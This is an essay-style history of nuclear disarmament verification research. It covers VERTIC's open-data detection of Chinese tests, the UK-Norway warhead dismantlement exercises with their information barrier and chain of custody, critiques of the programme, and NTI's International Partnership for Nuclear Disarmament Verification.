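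Vipin Gupta and Philip McNab ran the project. Gupta had tried the approach in 1992 at Imperial College, where he used commercial satellite images to predict that China was about to conduct a nuclear test. About three weeks after he published the prediction, Imperial detected the explosion in seismic data. The Independent described it as a very small test, far smaller than one China had carried out in May, and noted that China had made no particular attempt to hide it.

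For the 1993 project, Gupta and McNab automated the seismic part. The US National Earthquake Information Service sent VERTIC an electronic bulletin every 30 minutes. A program searched each bulletin for an event at the Chinese test site and set off an air-raid siren if it found one.

The satellite images and the seismic data made up for each other's weaknesses. Seismologists locate an explosion by comparing the times at which its P waves reach distant stations. These times depend on the rock along the way, which is imperfectly known, so the estimate can be off by kilometres. Satellite images can show the positions of roads and drilling sites much more precisely, but not the moment of an underground explosion. Gupta (1995), in *Locating nuclear explosions at the Chinese test site near Lop Nor*, combined both to locate 21 Chinese tests and published the distance and direction of the error in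 each test's first seismic estimate. Analysts can use such errors to correct the estimate for the next explosion at the same place.

VERTIC concluded that a global seismic network would be adequate for monitoring explosions above a few kilotons at known test sites, and that openly available data were enough to show this. One detection cannot establish a threshold, because it shows only that the data were good enough for an explosion of that size. The small test of 1992 is better evidence for the lower end of the range. The restriction to known test sites also matters, because the program was watching a place where China was expected to test. If it had watched a whole continent, ordinary earthquakes would have set off the siren, and someone would have had to work out which events were explosions.

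VERTIC needed no permission from Beijing, whereas NRDC had needed the Soviet government's permission to put instruments near Semipalatinsk. VERTIC still depended on an American government agency that chose to publish its data. Persbo named no funder for the project, but he wrote that it was principally designed to demonstrate that a test ban could be verified. VERTIC, like NRDC, therefore had an answer in mind before it began. This is less of a problem than it was for NRDC, because anyone who doubted VERTIC's result could obtain the same bulletins and buy the same images.

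Persbo called the project a forerunner of the monitoring network that now serves the CTBT. The two are similar, but there is no sign that the treaty's designers took the idea from VERTIC. The United States had agreed in 1993 to start negotiating the treaty, and governments had been planning seismic networks for a test ban since 1958. VERTIC's more important contribution may have been the publicity, because within hours journalists had a technical account of the test from someone outside government.

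Open seismic data were at issue again in February 2026, because the US allegation that China conducted a test in 2020 rested partly on public readings, which outside experts could again examine for themselves. Connecticut Public (2026) reported that a US official would not tell the broadcaster NPR whether there was additional intelligence.

### A commission on the test ban in 2000

The US Senate voted against the CTBT in 1999, partly because of doubts about verification. VERTIC's staff felt the senators had heard false or misleading claims and allowed too little time to examine them. The centre therefore set up an independent commission of 14 experts from 11 countries. The British and German governments and three American philanthropic groups (the John Merck Fund, the Ploughshares Fund and Rockefeller Family Philanthropic Offices) paid for it.

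The commission started work in August 2000. To finish before the American presidential election, it drafted its report by email and met once, in London in late October. It concluded that monitors could detect one-kiloton explosions with high confidence in every environment, and much smaller ones in some cases. Unlike the senators, it also considered resources outside the treaty's network, including commercial satellites and thousands of scientific seismic stations.

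The members considered three ways of cheating. They dismissed two of them, hiding a test in another event and testing where nobody could identify the culprit, because they could find no credible example of how either would work. They spent more time on muffling a test in a large cavity. They concluded that even an experienced nuclear-weapon state would have trouble digging the cavity, keeping it secret and evading every kind of sensor at once.

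Findlay, who chaired the commission, thought its mixture of insiders and outsiders made the findings credible. He was partly right, since seismologists had to defend their claims to people from other fields. But some members worked for the body building the treaty's monitoring system, and no member came from a developing country. The report also reached Washington shortly before a change of president, and the United States has still not ratified the treaty.

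### Could the IAEA verify disarmament?

By 2012 VERTIC had shifted its focus from nuclear tests to the weapons themselves. It had already helped to start the exercises on warhead dismantlement between Britain and Norway, two friendly countries. It now studied who could verify dismantlement on behalf of all other countries, and the IAEA was the obvious candidate. The study ran until 2015 and involved 58 researchers from five governments and one intergovernmental organization.

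The legal case was fairly simple. In *The IAEA and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, an introduction that VERTIC published with Norwegian government money, Chalmers (2015) pointed out that the agency's statute lets it apply safeguards to any arrangement between states if the parties ask. The Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA had investigated how the agency could monitor surplus weapon material in classified forms, was also a precedent of sorts.

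Chalmers also explained why an outside inspector would be useful. Two nuclear-weapon states that trust each other might agree to disarm with only light checks. Other countries would see almost nothing of the process, so they would have little reason to believe the two states.

The researchers first asked what was preventing the verification of warhead dismantlement, and what extra difficulties would arise if the inspectors came from an international body or from non-nuclear-weapon states. They then looked at how the IAEA would have to change, and what equipment and procedures its inspectors would need. Finally, they set out to design an exercise covering an imaginary state's whole nuclear programme, using computer models and tabletop games.

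That last part was broader than most research on the subject. Besides dismantling its warheads, a government that disarms has to dispose of the plutonium and uranium, stop its weapon design work and close the plants that made the material. Inspectors then have to watch its civil nuclear industry for as long as the agreement lasts. The study found that existing projects had concentrated on warheads and left much of the rest unexplored. Nobody had reviewed the IAEA's existing safeguards technology to see what would also work for disarmament, so researchers risked paying to develop tools that already existed.

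The research found that industrially advanced non-nuclear-weapon states had considerable expertise and appeared capable of developing equipment. The IAEA also had excellent basic knowledge, but most of it was held by employees from nuclear-weapon states, so keeping it depended on whom the agency hired in future.

The most discouraging finding was that, while non-nuclear-weapon states supported a role for the IAEA, nuclear-armed states said nothing about it or publicly opposed it. Since the agency can act only when the parties ask it to, better equipment would not give its inspectors access.

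Bringing the IAEA in later may avoid part of this problem. Hibbs argued that the later the agency joins the process, the more its work will resemble the inspections it already carries out. A separate body could count the weapons and disguise the sensitive features of the material before handing it over to the IAEA. This would protect the secrets but leave warhead authentication, the hardest step, to an organization that does not exist yet.

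### Two years of talks with China

In 2014 the British Foreign Office agreed to pay for a Track 1.5 dialogue between officials and scholars from Britain and China. No similar British-Chinese initiative on nuclear issues existed, so the organizers drew on experience with chemical and biological arms control. VERTIC kept the talks mainly technical, although they also covered how equipment, procedures and policy fit together.

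At the last meeting, at the Royal Society in London in 2016, participants discussed China's technical approach to verified warhead dismantlement, among other subjects. The discussion is notable because China has taken little part in joint verification research. But Persbo gave no details of what the Chinese participants said in his short account, and he reported no joint experiment or equipment.

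The nuclear talks ended with the project, and its clearest practical benefit was in another field. According to Persbo, the exchange led to closer British-Chinese cooperation on removing and destroying old chemical weapons left in China after the Second World War, especially on safety training for the people who handle them. This suggests that the personal contacts were more useful than the agenda.

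### Making disarmament hard to reverse

In 2000, the members of the NPT called for nuclear disarmament to be irreversible, without working out what this meant. A country cannot forget how to build a bomb, so it can only make rebuilding slow, expensive and easy to notice. VERTIC published a first paper on the problem in 2011 and later joined a group of institutions led by King's College London, with support from the British and Norwegian governments.

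Under the NPT, as Hibbs explained, the IAEA checks that a government uses its declared nuclear material peacefully and has no undeclared material. After disarmament, inspectors' main task would instead be to detect or deter a return to weapon production. A country could prepare to resume production while all of its declared material was still in the right place, for example by keeping a design team together.

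Researchers call this remaining ability "latency". In a project for the US State Department, VERTIC has been listing possible signs of latency and matching each to a suitable monitoring technique. It worked with Open Nuclear Network (ONN), a research group in Vienna, and the two tested some of the ideas in a tabletop exercise.

VERTIC and the University of York also commissioned four papers. Three are case studies of a former nuclear-weapon state, a country that has no weapons but could build them quickly, and one that would be reluctant to disarm. The fourth examines how technical, legal and political safeguards affect one another. A workshop in Rio de Janeiro in December 2023 added a Latin American view.

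This is the most speculative of VERTIC's projects, since no nuclear-armed state is disarming. Some of it could be useful sooner, because a list of signs that a disarmed country is rearming should largely work for a country moving towards its first bomb.

### Who pays

VERTIC had an income of about £1.35 million in 2020 and 12 employees, according to Open Charities' *The Verification Research Training and Information Centre (VERTIC)*. The following figures for two later years come from VERTIC's *Trustees' report and financial statements* for the year to October 2024.

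| | Year to October 2023 | Year to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | £2,175,373 | £1,726,539 |
| Income not tied to a project | £391,900 | £126,916 |
| Grants for verification and monitoring | £944,693 | £1,052,979 |
| Grants for national legislation work | £838,781 | £454,479 |
| Grants for sanctions and compliance work | none | £92,165 |
| Total spending | £1,476,783 | £1,782,360 |
| Unrestricted reserves at year end | £1,222,585 | £1,109,725 |

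Foreign ministries supplied £1,282,600 of VERTIC's 2024 income, or 74%. The US State Department funded 11 of the 23 projects that it described for that year, most of them about biological weapons. Norway paid for work on nuclear disarmament verification, and Canada for research on North Korea.

VERTIC does not report income from nuclear work separately. Its verification and monitoring programme received 61% of VERTIC's income in 2024, up from 43% the year before, but the programme also covers chemical and biological weapons. Seven of the programme's 13 projects were mainly nuclear. If these were about average in size, nuclear work brought in about a third of VERTIC's income. The share could be higher, because the North Korean project is large and has run for years.

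Private foundations seem to have become less important to VERTIC. In 2015, three of the eight funders it listed were private foundations: the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Rufford Foundation. In the 2024 report, no private foundation is listed as a project funder. VERTIC's managers wanted more money from outside government, but wrote that they had been unable to spend much time looking for it. They had more than doubled their funding applications that year but won about as many as before. They described the lack of steady money for administration and core costs as a "chronic problem" for organizations like theirs.

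VERTIC's reserves were almost four times the trustees' minimum of three months' running costs, and a small organization can survive a bad year or two on that. Replacing the State Department's funding would be harder. The department has since made the cuts to arms control work that the Federation of American Scientists warned about. When the trustees approved the accounts in July 2025, they still expected to have enough money to continue.

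### Independence and the choice of topics

VERTIC answers doubts about its independence by saying, in *Building Trust Through Verification*, that it does all its work in an "objective and impartial manner". Persbo made a similar claim about the IAEA study, saying that its findings were reached independently and were free from policy bias.

There is some support for this. The study's conclusion about nuclear-armed states can hardly have pleased Britain or the United States, which were both on VERTIC's list of funders in 2015. But Norway, which has no nuclear weapons and wants other countries to give theirs up, paid for the published introduction. A more demanding case would be a finding that a government paying VERTIC had broken an agreement. VERTIC caught China testing in 1993, but none of the projects described here produced a similar finding about one of its funders.

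Funders' influence over VERTIC's topics is easier to see than their influence over its findings. In 2024, 93% of VERTIC's income was tied to particular projects, so a ministry had usually agreed to a question before anyone started work on it. None of these questions is improper, and VERTIC can propose its own. But its staff have little paid time for work that no ministry has requested, and few governments seem likely to commission two researchers to connect an earthquake bulletin to an air-raid siren.

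But government funding also brings access to officials. Chinese officials would probably not have discussed warhead dismantlement with a London charity if the Foreign Office had not backed it. A group funded only by donations would have more freedom to choose its subjects, but fewer officials would attend its meetings.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

VERTIC used open data to study a single explosion in 1993. Its largest recent nuclear project uses open data to study North Korea's whole weapons programme, and the Canadian government has funded it for more than six years. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California first collected open-source information on the country's mines, reactors and plants. VERTIC entered this information into software from Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory, which estimates how much plutonium and enriched uranium such facilities could have produced. The Royal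 United Services Institute, a London think tank, then used the estimates to work out what inspectors should check first. ONN, which Persbo now directs, joined later to study satellite images and weapon-building.

VERTIC and ONN presented the findings to diplomats and experts in Vienna on 26 March 2026, as ONN reported in *VERTIC and ONN Present Multi-Year Project Findings on the DPRK's Nuclear Programme* (2026). North Korea has not admitted IAEA inspectors since 2009, so nobody can compare the estimates with measurements on the ground. If talks resumed, negotiators could still compare the estimates with whatever North Korea declared.

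VERTIC's other main line of work is training for countries that have no nuclear weapons. With Norwegian money, it has helped set up regional centres for disarmament verification in Latin America, Central Asia and Africa. In October 2025, VERTIC and its Latin American partner, the NPSGlobal foundation, held an online discussion of a proposed international group of scientific and technical experts on disarmament verification (announced in VERTIC 2025). In April 2026, VERTIC helped the University of the Western Cape run a two-day workshop in Cape Town, where Persbo spoke, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Andreas Persbo Speaks at Cape Town Workshop on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2026).

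VERTIC has also returned to test-ban verification, the subject it started with. The British government funded a project, which ended in March 2024, on how the CTBT's members could resolve a suspicion that one of them had conducted a nuclear test. ONN led the work, and VERTIC studied the treaty's consultation and clarification procedures, which experts had largely neglected. Its staff visited Semipalatinsk as part of the research. Less than two years later, the American allegation against China raised this kind of suspicion, but the procedures were not available because the treaty was still not in force.

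## The UK-Norway warhead dismantlement exercises and VERTIC's part in them

In June 2009, British inspectors spent several days following a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt through a Norwegian nuclear site while technicians took it apart. The exercise involved two fictional countries and was part of the UK-Norway Initiative, the first joint research on warhead dismantlement between a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state. VERTIC helped to start the project and then served as an independent observer.

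### How the project began

Britain had studied how to verify reductions in nuclear weapons since 1998, when the new Labour government promised such research in its defence review. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes British warheads, did the work. The government presented the results at the 2005 NPT review conference and offered to work with other countries.

Norway was interested, and in 2006 it set up a study group of its own experts, who politely criticized the British papers. According to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, VERTIC's September 2010 account of the project by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, the Norwegians detected some "technological opportunism". They thought the British scientists had asked which methods they already had instead of what inspectors would need. They also warned that non-nuclear-weapon states might not trust an information barrier that only weapons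 scientists had designed.

*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the two governments' report to that year's NPT conference, credits the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, the British Ministry of Defence and VERTIC with starting the technical exchange in late 2006. Persbo and Bjørningstad (2008) recalled that about 20 people met in London in March 2007 and agreed on joint research. Persbo was then a senior researcher at VERTIC, and Bjørningstad worked for the radiation authority. The other Norwegian participants were the Institute for Energy Technology, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and NORSAR, a seismic research centre. AWE joined the Ministry of Defence on the British side.

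The offer therefore came from Britain, and Norwegian criticism shaped what followed. Early on, VERTIC mostly brought the two sides together. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because two friendly governments could probably have arranged a meeting on their own. NRDC had needed to negotiate access to the Soviet Union, but Britain and Norway both already wanted the project.

The British Ministry of Defence and the Norwegian Foreign Ministry paid for the exercises, according to *NWS and NNWS* (Høibråten, 2011), a talk by the chief scientist of the Norwegian defence institute. The Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for VERTIC's published account.

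### Torland and Luvania

The planners invented a treaty to avoid any risk of breaching the NPT's ban on helping other countries make nuclear weapons. Under the "Portland Pact", the Kingdom of Torland, a nuclear-weapon state, declared it would dismantle its last ten Odin gravity bombs. It invited inspectors from the Republic of Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, to monitor the work. The exercise dealt with only one of the ten, supposedly a 30-kiloton plutonium bomb.

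Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state, and Britain played Luvania. The Norwegians guarding the mock bomb knew no real warhead secrets, so they could not reveal any. The roles also made each side see the problem from the other's position. Cobalt-60, which emits gamma rays but cannot fuel a bomb, stood in for the plutonium. The planners made a Norwegian nuclear site look like Torland's "atomic weapons laboratory", using only features that any weapons complex might have. They also wrote national histories for both countries, including a record of Torland's nuclear tests.

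One drawback of reversing the roles was that the Norwegians had to guess what a nuclear power would most want to hide. The planners also left out cheating, so the exercise could show whether the procedures were workable and where they were weak, but not how often inspectors would catch a host trying to deceive them.

### Negotiating access, December 2008

On the first visit, the inspectors saw the buildings and negotiated what they would be allowed to do there. They wanted two safeguards at every point, in case the first failed. Torland agreed to many requests only "in principle", which left it able to refuse later. This was sensible, because several harmless answers can together reveal a secret.

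Motives were hard to judge. Luvania's inspectors, for example, asked to measure the bomb outside its container, arguing that this would prove the radiation came from the bomb rather than from something packed beside it. Torland suspected a trick and refused. The inspectors later admitted that they had partly wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape. The British participants thought a real host would probably have refused too.

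The two sides wrote their bargain into a monitoring agreement, but it lacked detail. There was no time for more negotiation, so the planners filled the gaps themselves and gave the players the minutes of an imaginary workshop. Many of the British players arrived in June without having read them.

### Following the bomb, June 2009

The inspectors' main task was to maintain a chain of custody, an unbroken record showing that nobody had swapped or tampered with the bomb or its parts. It ran from the bomb's arrival at the dismantlement building until its pit, the fissile core, was in a monitored store. The difficulty was that Torland would not let them watch the most important steps, when technicians removed the nuclear package from the bomb casing and then separated the pit from the explosives. The inspectors therefore controlled the room instead:

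1. They swept the empty room with gamma and neutron detectors to make sure that it contained no hidden radioactive material.
2. They sealed possible ways out and checked all people and equipment passing through the remaining entrance.
3. They used the information barrier to check the sealed container that was supposed to hold the bomb.
4. The hosts took the sealed container inside and did their work out of sight.
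5. When the containers came out, the one declared to hold the fissile part had to pass the information barrier again. Ordinary detectors had to show that all the others contained nothing radioactive.
6. The inspectors sealed the container with the fissile part and swept the room once more.

If the radioactive material went in with the bomb, came out in one container and none stayed behind, that container must hold the bomb's core. This reasoning depends on the detectors finding all the radioactive material. A host could try to hide some behind shielding, but using both gamma and neutron detectors made this harder, because shielding that stops gamma rays well often does little to stop neutrons.

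Torland supplied the seals, so it could have kept spares. To guard against this, the inspectors mixed glitter into glue, put some on each seal and photographed the random pattern. Later they switched back and forth between old and new photographs on a screen, where any difference would appear to jump.

Torland took its own precautions. It took away phones and watches, issued numbered notepads and pens, and read the inspectors' notes before releasing them. The rules also required a change of clothes, partly so that nobody could carry out tiny samples of material. Inspectors could not bring tissues, although several had bad colds.

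The exercise ran into many problems with seals. Some peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The hosts had covered some of their tools with sheets, so the inspectors could not seal the tools or rule out that something was hidden among them. An employee who had not been told about the exercise pulled on a sealed door, and the players had to consult imaginary camera footage to establish that nothing worse had happened.

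The most serious lapse was Torland's. Under the agreement, host staff were to take all the measurements, but the hosts were short of people and the inspectors sometimes outnumbered them. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledged that some inspectors had the chance to take measurements unsupervised, but Cliff and colleagues wrote that, through a misunderstanding, the inspectors took all the measurements. This is probably an exaggeration, since NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) includes a photograph of a host operating the information barrier while an inspector looks on. Still, in a real weapons plant, an inspector left alone with an ordinary detector for even a few minutes could learn secrets.

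Luvania reported high confidence that the objects declared as the Odin bomb had gone through the whole dismantlement process, but it could not confirm that they had ever been an Odin bomb. VERTIC wrote that the team could have only "some confidence" even in the first finding, and that the hosts' openness had contributed to the stronger verdict. It suggested starting the chain of custody earlier, for example when a crew removes the warhead from its missile or aircraft.

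### What the observer could see and publish

VERTIC followed the joint planning from 2007 and observed the exercises. It could write about them because the whole project was unclassified, which depended on using a mock weapon. If a real warhead had been present, the British government would have had strong reasons to exclude VERTIC, a London charity.

In their published account, the governments were frank about the technical faults, including the peeling seals and the shortage of staff, but VERTIC, the observer, wrote more about the people. It reported that the Norwegians had accused the British of demanding access just to "probe the limits of the envelope", and that the debates were at times heated. Norway's head of security also disagreed with his own side, which granted access unless it had a specific reason to refuse, because he wanted the inspectors to justify each request.

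Cliff and colleagues also wrote that one of Britain's important aims was to make non-nuclear-weapon states understand how complicated dismantlement is, and that working out practical inspection procedures would be a bonus. This is more candid than the official list of objectives, and it matters for the later argument about whether the research was serious.

VERTIC had ties to both governments. Slides from the UK-Norway Initiative list it as a project partner, and the British and Norwegian foreign ministries and the Norwegian radiation authority all helped fund it in 2010. Des Browne, the British defence secretary when the project began, wrote the preface to VERTIC's report and said that its involvement had greatly enhanced the credibility of the work. VERTIC therefore had some reason to be kind, but its report contains enough awkward detail to be worth reading alongside the governments' own.

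### A box that both sides can trust

The information barrier was the other half of the project. It had a germanium detector, like the one the American scientists took aboard the *Slava*, and an electronic unit. The unit compared the gamma rays with those of the declared material, showed a green or red light, and then deleted the data.

The two countries agreed on one design and each built a prototype. The inspectors used the system four times in the 2009 exercise and got a green light every time. This was a fairly weak test, since nobody tried to fool the system and it only had to recognise cobalt.

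Giving both sides a reason to trust the light was harder, since each could suspect the other of altering the box. In Field Test 34, an American trial in 1967, the hosts had tampered with inspection instruments to make nuclear material look less pure than it was, and the inspectors' detection rate was only 4%.

Cliff and colleagues noted that even this low rate might deter someone who had to cheat often. If each of 20 attempts has a 4% chance of discovery, the chance that inspectors catch at least one is

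1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A host who used the same undetectable trick 20 times would be in much less danger.

The British and Norwegian designers tried to make tampering easier to find by using simple commercial parts and dividing the unit into modules. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the data processor, which had handled the secret measurements.

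VERTIC's authors favoured going further and having the host build several identical units. The inspectors would choose some to take away and examine, and both sides would keep the rest under seal for use. If the host built ten units and rigged five, and the inspectors took three at random, the chance that all three were clean would be 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or one in twelve. The host would therefore run a high risk of being caught, as long as the inspectors could recognise a rigged unit when they took it apart.

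That condition is hard to meet, particularly for software. The team later wrote the barrier's program twice to see which version would be easier to check. One version was in Ada, a programming language that is fairly easy to read but needs another program, a compiler, to translate it for the machine. The other was in assembly code, which is harder to read but much closer to what the machine runs.

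The detector was another weak point because it always receives the complete signal, so someone could copy or change the data before the software filters them. According to VERTIC, the 2009 design did not address this. During the exercise, the players only pretended to authenticate the inspection equipment, because doing it properly was too difficult.

The team tested the barrier on plutonium in 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, using samples of a few hundred grams, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, present. After improving the calculation, they tested it again in 2014 on samples of known composition. In a laboratory, it could now determine whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two countries' report to the next NPT conference, still called it a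 research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. The team put the full design and code online in 2016 so that others could examine and build on them.

Even a perfect version of the exercises would leave open whether the container held a real warhead. Officials call this the "initialization problem", and without a solution, the rest of the chain of custody proves little. The exercises were never meant to solve it. Persbo and Bjørningstad had written beforehand that absolute confirmation was "a fool's errand", because it would mean opening the weapon and comparing it with its design. In 2010 the two governments thought a non-nuclear-weapon state could help maintain the chain of custody, but they could not say what part it might play in authenticating warheads.

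### Norway inspects a British site

In December 2010 the two countries took their natural roles, with Norwegian inspectors visiting an AWE site in Britain, in an area unrelated to warhead dismantlement. The planners told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything.

This visit went much worse for the inspectors. They received no building plans, and the hosts described the storage building so vaguely that the two sides misunderstood each other about its purpose. The hosts would not explain how the warhead container was made, so the Norwegians could not judge whether their seals would work on it. Fire and explosives rules reduced the time they had. They left without knowing how someone might smuggle material out of the building.

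The difference between the two exercises suggests that Luvania's high confidence in 2009 was largely due to a helpful host, although the 2010 visit was also shorter and covered only the first stage of the process. The researchers noticed that the host's behaviour could affect inspectors' confidence and asked King's College London to help study this. King's distinguished confidence, which rests on evidence, from trust, which is a belief about the other side's intentions. Inspectors who get on well with their hosts can easily mistake trust for confidence. From 2013, students from six countries, including Russia and Egypt, played inspectors and hosts in Norway while researchers varied the technical information and the behaviour they encountered.

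The 2010 visit also had a political result. Norwegian participants later said it convinced them that British concerns about secrecy were genuine, which was close to what Britain had wanted all along. A country that hopes to inspect a weapons plant one day needs to know what the staff there will refuse to show it, though a sceptic could say that Norway had learned to accept British excuses.

In 2015 the two governments concluded that the right technical solution depended heavily on what a treaty required and how much the host had to declare. They had begun by looking for solutions that might work under any treaty. An information barrier cannot check a warhead's mass, for example, if the host will not state a minimum mass. If the governments are right, some of this research cannot be finished before negotiations begin.

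### Substance or performance?

In 2007 the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said she wanted Britain to be a "disarmament laboratory". *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019), published by the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, took its title from her phrase and is the most detailed critique of the programme. It asked whether Britain was preparing to verify disarmament or mainly using the research for diplomacy. Plant ran the nuclear policy programme at the Royal United Services Institute and knew the project well, having given a presentation on the information barrier with Høibråten in 2016.

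Plant argued that verification research gave ministers something to offer critics in the Labour Party. Many of its members disliked nuclear weapons, but its leaders had decided to keep them. In March 2007, the same month as the London meeting, more than a quarter of Labour MPs voted against their own government's plans for the nuclear force. Plant thought responding to these critics was a significant motive but not the only one, since the ministers concerned seemed genuinely reluctant to keep the weapons.

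He also estimated the research budget at £2–3 million a year, which he put at less than 0.01% of spending on the nuclear weapons programme. The percentage seems to be a mistake, because it compares one year of research with the £40 billion that the weapons programme was due to cost over a decade. The annual share is still tiny, at about 0.05% to 0.075%.

Plant's most interesting evidence came from AWE's work with American laboratories, which began in 2000 and which neither government disclosed until President Obama's second term. The partners had measured real British warheads during dismantlement. In 2011 they rehearsed an inspection in a working British weapons plant, using a realistic mock-up with actual fissile material. Plant judged that this work was far more substantial than the Norwegian project but received far less publicity.

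This evidence only partly supports the charge that Britain was acting for show. It suggests that the Norwegian project was the one for show, but a government interested only in appearances would have had little reason to do the more serious work in secret. Britain probably wanted both technical knowledge and diplomatic credit, and pursued them through different partners.

Plant himself gave the UK-Norway Initiative considerable credit. Both governments had faced suspicion that they might break the NPT, and neither knew how the other worked. He wrote that if cooperation between nuclear and non-nuclear-weapon states now seems normal, that is a sign of the project's success. He thought its early value lay "principally in its nature rather than its content".

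In a Foreign Office presentation, *Technical Challenges in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Chambers (2020) defended the research more generally, arguing that work done now builds momentum and gives Britain a voice in later negotiations. The presentation was not framed as an answer to Plant. The claim about momentum is hard to test. The claim about a voice is plausible, but it is itself a diplomatic reason for the research, so it does not really contradict Plant.

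The research could become useful quickly if politics changed, which was Hibbs's reason for keeping such work going. Plant wanted Britain to do more because he accepted that politics might change. He proposed that the government publish a strategy, pay independent academics to work on the subject, and plan for inspections when it designed new warheads and weapons plants. At the time, it had promised only to consider how its new warhead assembly plant might help with verification.

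I find the strongest part of the critique in what Britain had left undone.

The UK had cut its own arsenal several times without letting outsiders verify the cuts. Plant also warned the Nordic countries against becoming "diplomatic cover" for nuclear powers that did not share their aims. He did not apply this warning to VERTIC, but an independent observer that adds credibility to a government project runs a similar risk.

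### The Quad, and VERTIC after the exercises

In 2015 Britain and Norway joined the United States and Sweden in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Its main event was LETTERPRESS, a two-week exercise in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. The participants used the old weapon stores and casings and containers from the WE177, a British bomb retired in 1998.

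The LETTERPRESS scenario was closer to a treaty that governments might sign, because it dealt with withdrawing warheads from deployment. Dismantlement under inspection would probably come late in any disarmament process. The Quad said in a statement that the players tested chain of custody during storage and transport, and ways to check that the host had declared everything at the site. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019), a paper by participants, reported that a multinational inspection team had worked successfully within the exercise. One senior Swede told Plant that they had never learned more in two weeks.

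The Quad was less open than the UK-Norway Initiative had been. When Plant wrote in October 2019, the Quad had given general briefings but had not published a detailed report like the one that followed the Norwegian exercises. He also noticed that it had first promised other countries a model verification protocol but by 2018 was offering "model verification strategies", a weaker commitment. He suspected that Britain and the United States were more comfortable with the later wording.

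The work continued in two groups, one on strategies and one on technologies, with plans running to 2022, according to the website Hiroshima for Peace. Some of the work also passed to the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a larger group of states that NTI helped to set up. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that the partnership's members toured RAF Honington and heard from LETTERPRESS participants. Høibråten later led the inspectors in one of the partnership's exercises.

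VERTIC became less involved in the official work. Plant dated the decline of its observer role to the years after 2010, the governments' 2015 report does not mention it, and the Quad's members are all governments. Once British and Norwegian officials knew each other, they no longer needed a go-between, and the more realistic exercises took place at sites where an outside observer was harder to accommodate.

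VERTIC also sought to involve countries that had not taken part in the exercises. Its *Multilateral verification exploring new ideas* announced a meeting planned for March 2012 in South Africa with the Institute for Security Studies, a research group there, to discuss how multiple states could verify disarmament together. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) examined the idea of an international group of specialists, and VERTIC was still discussing that idea in 2025.

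## NTI and the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification

The exercises in Norway and Britain gave officials from one non-nuclear-weapon state some practice at inspecting a warhead's dismantlement. In 2014 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) proposed extending this kind of work to many more countries. By March 2015 officials from 26 countries were meeting in Washington as the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV).

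Former US senator Sam Nunn and the philanthropist Ted Turner founded NTI in 2001 to reduce the dangers of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and Turner pledged much of its early money. Before the partnership began, NTI had offered to help pay for an international reserve of reactor fuel.

### The Verification Pilot Project

NTI's proposal came out of its Verification Pilot Project, which began in 2012. Corey Hinderstein, then a vice president of NTI, led the project. More than 40 experts from a dozen countries joined three working groups. One studied how countries could declare their warheads and nuclear material, and how others could check the declarations. Another studied what satellite images, social media and other public data could add to government monitoring. The third studied how more countries could take part. In July 2014, NTI published the project's conclusions in *Innovating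 Verification*, a series of four reports.

The group on declarations included staff from three American national laboratories, an IAEA safeguards official and academics from Harvard and Hamburg. It also included Steinar Høibråten of the Norwegian defence institute and David Keir of VERTIC, who had once worked at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The Russian researcher Anatoli Diakov and the Indian physicist Ramamurti Rajaraman were members too, but the group had nobody from China. NTI did not ask members to endorse every finding, so the reports are NTI's own summary of the discussions.

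NTI partnered from the start with the US departments of State, Defense and Energy and the governments of Britain, Norway and Sweden, and its talks with them produced the subjects for the three groups. Rose Gottemoeller, who later announced the partnership for the State Department, was one of the officials NTI thanked for shaping the project. One of the American laboratories checked the work for classified information. Some of the people who received the reports had helped to choose the questions, so the reports were not quite outside advice.

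### What the reports recommended

Much of the technical work concerned baseline declarations. A country might dismantle 100 warheads in front of inspectors, but this would mean little if nobody knew how many it had to begin with. NTI suggested that a first declaration could give only a country's totals for warheads, highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Countries could add details later as other governments asked for more assurance. If declaring all three totals was too much, they could start with one category, such as deployed warheads or the plutonium from retired weapons.

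To check a warhead declaration, inspectors would have to authenticate each object and give it a unique identity, so that the owner could not present the same warhead twice or replace it with a fake. Neither step would reveal a warhead that the owner had left out of the declaration. The group on declarations hoped that the public data studied by its colleagues might help detect such omissions.

Some of the recommendations were more mundane, such as developing a standard container for classified objects. Hinderstein told a trade newsletter that nobody had ever tried to do this (Jacobson and Bradley, 2014, *Int'l Community Needs to Do More To Strengthen Nuclear Verification*). A radiation reading depends on the distance between the object and the container wall, and on whatever fills the space between them. A common design would let inspectors calibrate their instruments once instead of working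 out these effects for a different container with every weapon.

NTI also wanted governments to reconsider what they classify. If inspectors could measure some properties directly, they would need fewer information barriers. The reports pointed out that the United States and Russia were exchanging the coordinates of their delivery vehicles under New START, which would have been unthinkable ten years earlier. Hinderstein accepted that some warhead data would always have to stay secret.

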